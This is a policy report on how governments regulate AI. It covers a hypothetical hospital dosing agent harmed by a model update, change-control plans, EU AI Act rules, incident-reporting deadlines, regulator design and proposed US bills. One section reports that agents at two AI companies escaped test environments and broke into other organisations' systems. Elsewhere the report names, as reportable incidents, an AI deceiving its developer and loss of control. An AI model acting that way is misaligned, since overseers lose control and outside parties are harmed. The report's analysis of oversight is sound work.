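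Britain's Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Both measures are useful, but a company can be punished for an omission only after somebody discovers it. The UN's new rules will require cars to record safety data, which would make omissions easier to find if regulators can obtain the original records.

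The same principle applies in medicine. Utah relies on the company's own case comparisons in its prescription pilot, but it should be able to draw its own sample of cases from the logs.

### A change plan for the medication agent

A regulator can approve foreseeable changes before they happen. The FDA does this through a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Such a plan can accompany an application by any of the three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI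 for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Suppose the FDA had authorised the medication agent as a device. An invented plan might work like this:

| Change | Approved in advance? | Test or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the dosing component on newer patient records | Yes | At least as accurate as the old version on 10,000 new cases, overall and for each laboratory and patient group |
| Read results from a new type of laboratory machine | Yes | No misread results in 3,000, which suggests an error rate below 1 in 1,000 |
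| Change the wording of the pharmacist's list | Yes | Pharmacists catch at least as many hidden errors as before |
| Move to a general-purpose model that the plan does not cover | No | New review |
| Treat children as well as adults | No | New review, because the intended use changes |
| Increase doses without a pharmacist's approval | No | New review, because the agent's role changes |
| Lower one of the plan's pass marks | No | Probably a new review of the plan |

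The separate results for each laboratory matter most in the kidney example. Suppose the old version gets 9,700 of the 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 9,750. But at one laboratory, which supplied 300 of the cases, the number of wrong doses rises from 9 to 30. A plan with only an overall pass mark would still let the developer release the update.

If an update fails a test, the developer must keep the old version, correct the new one or apply for a review. It shouldn't repeat the test until the update happens to pass.

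Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been updated in much this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update, which was made under an FDA-authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original, both for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developer tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and had to show that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

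*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give a device blanket permission to keep learning by itself, take on new uses or replace its model. A manufacturer that wants to revise the plan after release may need a new submission, according to RAPS (2024).

Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. For 28% of those plans, public information lacked at least one of four elements the researchers looked for, such as how the company would tell users about a change. The researchers did not establish why so few companies use the plans, but one likely reason is that a company has to predict its updates before it knows what will go wrong.

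The plans are still the best existing way to approve routine changes. They let the regulator set the test before the developer has an update it wants to release, and they don't delay an urgent correction that the plan already covers. But the FDA should check a sample of the test results itself, because otherwise the developer alone judges whether its updates pass.

### When the model changes underneath the product

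Under the EU's AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. This resembles the FDA's approach, except that where the Act allows self-assessment, the provider approves its own plan.

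Under this definition, the update in the hospital example could well be a substantial modification of the agent if the agent no longer met the Act's accuracy requirements. But the agent developer, which would have to arrange the new assessment, might not know that anything had changed.

The Act requires the agent developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. That contract should let the agent developer stay on a fixed version of the model while it tests the next one. It should also require the model developer to give notice of any change and keep the old version available for a set period. A model developer that cannot offer these terms is a poor supplier for a system that sets doses, however capable its model is. The hospital should also get notice and be able to delay the switch.

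The agent developer also needs a way to detect unannounced changes, and could do so by rerunning a fixed set of cases every night. If it used 50 cases from the affected laboratory that the old version had got right, there would be about a 98% chance of the faulty update getting at least one wrong. Generative models can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer would repeat any failed case before raising an alarm. The test costs little to run and doesn't depend on the model developer's honesty.

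A detected change may require replacing only some of the evidence for a system's safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues use software to rebuild part of the safety case for an inspection robot. They propose sorting the case's claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Engineers would then replace the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking account of danger and cost. The team has so far built only the design stage of this scheme. For the medication agent, a new model would cast doubt on the error rate but not on the proof of the separate dose limiter.

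Under European guidance from 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold leaves another gap because it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. A hospital could change every dosing recommendation with a tiny fraction of that computing power, although it might still have duties under the Act as the provider of a high-risk system.

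### Fifteen days or 72 hours

If an update gets through and harms someone, the deadline for reporting it depends on the product and the place.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Share it with other officials and publish an anonymised yearly summary; the attorney general can seek penalties |
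| New York, frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Review it and report on incidents; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Illinois, frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2029; the attorney general can seek penalties |
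| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National regulator | Order a fix, withdrawal or recall |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | The Commission can require fixes or restrict or withdraw the model |
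| US medical devices | Usually 30 days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA, the manufacturer or both | The FDA can inspect and order a recall |

European authorities can do more in response to a report than American ones can, although the American deadlines are shorter. The three state laws rely mainly on publicity and penalties, and a penalty doesn't take a dangerous model out of use.

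The state laws also cover few incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the Illinois law: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property. The hospital's overdoses would almost certainly not qualify, so the device rules would have to cover them. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not qualify either.

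The Illinois deadline starts when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly may not have those facts for months, so a 72-hour limit does little without a duty to look for incidents. Illinois partly deals with this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

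A fast report can also leave out important facts, as Cruise's did. The Illinois report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. That is enough for the first 72 hours, but the state should then be able to demand the logs, the model version and a fuller account within a few weeks. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, which Ziosi helped to write, says that California must make sure it receives sufficient information about serious incidents and that it still has to decide how to sort the reports.

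Other operators need the information too. If 50 hospitals use the same medication agent, a warning from the first to notice the kidney problem could protect patients in the other 49. An anonymised summary a year later would come too late for those patients. The regulator should require the developer to warn every operator as soon as there is good reason to suspect a dangerous fault, and should send the warning itself if the developer delays. The hospitals could then suspend the agent's dose changes for kidney patients while the investigators worked out which company was responsible.

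## Should one AI regulator hold the powers, or several existing ones?

No single regulator is well placed to handle the model update behind the hospital's overdoses. A medical regulator may have no power over the company that released it, and a regulator of AI models would know little about blood thinners. Some proposals would create a single AI regulator, while others would leave the work to each industry's existing regulators. The EU regulates AI models and their uses separately. A fourth idea, "regulatory markets", would have governments license private regulators that companies must hire.

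### One regulator, many, or a split

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a US Senate committee in May 2023 for a new agency to license the most capable models, much like the "FDA for algorithms" that Andrew Tutt had proposed. The main reason to want a single agency is that it would keep scarce experts together. If a government can hire 60 people who know how to test frontier models and spreads them over 12 agencies, each gets five. A single agency could also notice patterns that separate regulators might miss. If a faulty update harmed kidney patients, delayed insurance claims and disrupted a laboratory's ordering system, three regulators would each see a handful of odd cases. But an agency responsible for every use of AI would have to judge drug doses, loans and braking distances, which would duplicate much of the work of existing regulators.

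Britain has mostly relied on its existing regulators. In 2023 the government asked them to apply five common principles to AI, each in its own field. Several American agencies took a similar approach that year, jointly announcing that their laws already covered automated systems. These regulators understand the work that AI is taking over, and many can act now. The FDA, for example, can order a device recall without waiting for Congress to define AI. But these regulators' powers usually cover only products, such as devices or cars, which a company that rents out a general-purpose model doesn't sell.

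Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them. One examination of a model can then benefit thousands of products, while a medical regulator still decides what counts as a safe dose. National authorities can also ask the Commission's panel of outside scientists for help, according to EUR-Lex. But the Commission and a national authority may each treat a fault as the other's responsibility.

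Some campaigners care less about the number of regulators than about who writes the standards. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter asking Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding rules. The group also called for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further, but it didn't ask for any particular agency. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which seldom campaign together.

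### Private regulators for hire

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, see two deficits in AI regulation. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules. Industry standards bodies have more of it, but voters never chose them to decide how much risk is worth accepting for a useful product. Hadfield and Clark would separate the two tasks:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve.
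2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every bank has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can choose which one.
4. The government makes rules to keep the private regulators honest and competing with one another.

A private regulator would have more power than an auditor, because it could write detailed requirements and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. They think governments are unlikely to build such tools themselves. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each. When the paper came out, Hadfield held posts at OpenAI and a university, and Clark worked at Anthropic. The scheme would regulate both companies.

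A draft federal bill of June 2026 included part of this idea. It would have required frontier developers to undergo audits by private organisations licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California has a related scheme for recognising auditors, but companies there don't have to hire one.

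The government can sensibly license private regulators only if it can tell good ones from bad. That is feasible for fraud, which happens often enough to count every month, but much harder for disasters. Suppose two private regulators each oversee ten developers for five years. Each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year under the good regulator, and a 1% chance under the bad one. The good regulator then has a 95% chance of seeing no disasters in the five years (0.999⁵⁰), but the bad one still has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). Developers who prefer an undemanding regulator could keep choosing the bad one for years before anybody had evidence against it.

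Shipping has long had a similar market. Many countries authorise private classification societies to inspect ships on their behalf, and the shipowner chooses and pays the society. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany and polluted the French coast. French courts later convicted the Italian society RINA, which had renewed the ship's certificate, along with the oil company Total and others. Classification societies still inspect most of the world's merchant fleet, and the EU now inspects them.

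Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to suit every problem. These markets look most promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as wrong doses or biased hiring decisions. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the government would have to test the private regulators' methods directly, which would require most of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

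### What each government can do now

The table shows the main powers as of December 2026.

| Place | Over a general-purpose model | Over a product built on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it and fine its provider | National authorities can order a fix or withdrawal |
| California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure and incident reports, with New York's and Illinois's duties starting in January 2027; Illinois adds audits from 2028 | Depends on the product |
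| US federal government | CAISI tests models with the developer's agreement | FDA, NHTSA and other agencies |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute tests models with the developer's agreement | Existing regulators, with a special law for self-driving vehicles |

The Commission has held its powers since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by asking a developer for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the developer's model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, in force since 10 August. They cover how a developer must give access to a model, how the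 Commission chooses experts, and the developer's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings.

The three state laws compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) rely on disclosure, and none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped to write defends California's choice on the grounds that regulating too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore has companies disclose evidence that it can use to write later rules. This approach was reasonable in 2025, but it is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken into outside systems, as the report acknowledges in calling for stronger evaluation.

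No federal statute sets up a frontier AI regulator. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop, so a future administration could close it or change its job as easily as this one renamed it. The White House has nevertheless kept models off the market, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic, but it has published no standard for using this power.

On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)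 reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Britain has good reason to seek other countries' agreement, since most leading developers are elsewhere. But until Britain legislates, its institute can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and a G20 agreement wouldn't by itself change that.

### Who could block a release in America?

Three bills would give the US government legal power to stop dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

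| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who may block a release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, which must approve each advanced model | Commerce Secretary |
| If officials do nothing | The developer can release the model | The developer has to wait | The developer can release a model that meets government standards |

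The last row shows the most important difference, though it is partly inferred from how each bill works. Suppose developers have 30 new models ready in a year and the regulator has time to decide on 20. Under MONITOR, the other ten wait, even though most are probably harmless, while under FRONTIER they go on sale without a decision, even though one may be dangerous. MONITOR's approach makes sense for a small number of very capable models but would work very badly for thousands of ordinary ones, so the final law's definition of "advanced" matters a lot.

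FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model could be hard to defend in court. SAFE AI would have the government set them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

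SAFE AI would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day Hashim and colleagues wrote about it, those measures would not apply until June 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have few of the embedded evaluators who could advise on whether to stop it.

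None of the three would override stronger state laws. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, isn't formally a sponsor of the new one. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in return for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Developers would find one national rule easier to follow, but states would be giving up existing laws in return for a federal regulator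 that hasn't been created.

Congress hasn't decided which department should regulate AI. A 2025 bill would have made the Department of Energy responsible for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Under a bill from July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). If Congress passed both bills, both departments could claim authority over the same model.

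CAISI already works within the Commerce Department, but the department's main purpose is to promote American business. Putting a frontier AI regulator there would combine promotion with safety regulation, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The regulator could still start inside Commerce to save time, provided its head has a fixed term and the Secretary cannot overrule its safety findings in private.

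### Amodei's rules and Sacks's objection

In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expanded an earlier call for an FAA-like body into a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training and releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the plan a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period goes further than aviation law, since the FAA doesn't stop Boeing from using a new aircraft design to develop its successor.

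Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Rules can favour large companies even if everyone is sincere, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the company. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and 4% from one that earns $500 million.

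A threshold can reduce this problem. The July version of FRONTIER required annual audits only for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company that has spent $1 billion can pay for an audit. A power to block Anthropic's own training also seems unlikely to mainly benefit Anthropic, unless the company expected its competitors to be blocked more often.

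An earlier episode gives Sacks better evidence. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic responded to the backlash by saying it would revise the bill. Sacks had attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. A law could easily have both faults if it required paperwork from many companies without setting real limits on what any of them could do.

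Regulators can also be captured when staff move between them and the companies they oversee, which is hard to avoid while so few people understand these models. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Governments need staff who have worked at AI companies. They should pay these staff enough to stay and bar them for a time from handling their former employers' cases.

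### Agents that left the test environment

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies disclosed the incidents, which are the first real test of the Commission's powers and occurred at a stage the AI Act may not cover.

By early September, the Commission had used its new powers to ask selected developers about security, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). The European Commission says its panel of scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating two companies. Both had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent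 formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations based in the EU. Officially, it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

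The companies' best defence would be Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, reads this as covering the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, likewise excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption makes sense because developers have to be able to study dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, and a rule that penalised every alarming test result would encourage companies to run fewer tests.

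The Commission could reply that the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised with Bloomberg. The Act supports this to some extent, because it requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from their "development" as well as their sale and use. The Commission could also reply that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another organisation's network is operating in the real world, but the provision seems to be meant for planned trials, and these incidents were unplanned.

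The answer may depend on which model was involved. If the company was already selling that model or a close variant, it would struggle to argue that the model had not reached the market. If its staff were using the model for everyday work, the company might already have put it into service, although Apollo Research says the status of general-purpose models used internally remains uncertain. The companies seem to have the stronger argument if the model had never left the research team. Europe's ordinary hacking laws would still apply, but they generally require intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in.

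A legislature could settle this without regulating research results. It could require any developer testing an agent with dangerous skills to keep it in a secure environment, log what it does and report an escape, whether or not the developer intends to sell the model. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses work under similar rules. SAFE AI goes further by having government evaluators test models before a company deploys them, even internally.

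### Forty people in Brussels

The AI Office had 140 staff before its powers took effect, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds.

Suppose 12 developers each release a new model every two months, or 72 models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes five people six weeks. The evaluations would take 2,160 person-weeks, which is full-time work for 49 people at 44 working weeks a year. The AI Office's safety staff also have to read incident reports and run investigations, so the office will have to choose which models to examine or rely on outsiders. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 scientists to the panel, but they are advisers with other jobs.

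The American and British bodies can test models but have no power to regulate them. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year. FedScoop reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. These sums are much smaller than the billions a leading developer can spend on computing, but testing a model costs far less than training one. Salaries are probably a bigger problem than budgets, because the few qualified specialists can earn much more at the companies they would be examining.

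Most countries have even less capacity to check what developers tell them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, or for limiting what a deployed system may do. Because the assessment uses only public information, it may miss a government that tests models in secret.

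Of the governments in the table above, only the EU can now insist on examining a general-purpose model. The US and Britain need the developer's consent. China requires many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials take part in that testing, so it is more than self-certification, but much of it covers the content of answers, including political content, rather than whether an agent will stay under control. Setting up a regulatory office is much easier than building a team that can tell whether a company's safety report is true.

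### Who could order the old model back?

In America, probably neither the FDA nor CAISI could make the model developer restore last month's version for the hospital. SAFE AI's emergency authority is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and officials would probably hesitate to use it over wrong kidney results at one hospital.

Europe's rules come closer to providing a remedy. Once the high-risk duties apply, a national authority investigating the agent could ask the AI Office for help if it couldn't get information about the model. The AI Office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. That would help explain the overdoses, but 30 days is a long time for patients on blood thinners. The Commission can also order changes to a model, but mainly where the developer has broken its own duties or the model poses a systemic risk. A fault that affects one laboratory's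 results would almost certainly be too small to count as a systemic risk. So even the EU, which has the most complete set of powers, has no obvious official who could order this fix.

Whoever had that power would need answers from several organisations before using it.

| Question | Who has the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the overdoses begin when the model changed? | Hospital, agent developer and model developer together |
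| Does the old version handle the same patients correctly? | Agent developer, if it can still run the old version |
| Are other hospitals affected? | Device regulator and the agent's other users |
| What did the update fix for everyone else? | Model developer |
| Does the old version have a known security flaw? | Model developer |

The fourth question is why a medical regulator should not hold this power alone. If 2,000 products use the model and the update made it worse for only three, restoring the old version everywhere could do more harm than the fault. The order should instead require the developer to keep the old version running for the customers who need it, which is cheaper and affects nobody else.

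A split between models and uses is therefore the most sensible arrangement, as long as the law connects the two regulators. The medical regulator would show that patients were being harmed and that the old version was safer for them. The model regulator, which could see the developer's records, would then have perhaps 48 hours to issue a limited order or refuse in writing. The order would expire after a few months, giving the agent developer time to test a newer version without keeping the old model available indefinitely.

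No order would be needed if the agent developer had built its product on a model with public weights, because it could keep running the old file for as long as it liked. But nobody would warn it about security flaws in that file. With a rented model, the hospital would still have to switch the agent off on the first day, because even a decision made within 48 hours would come after two more nights of dose changes.
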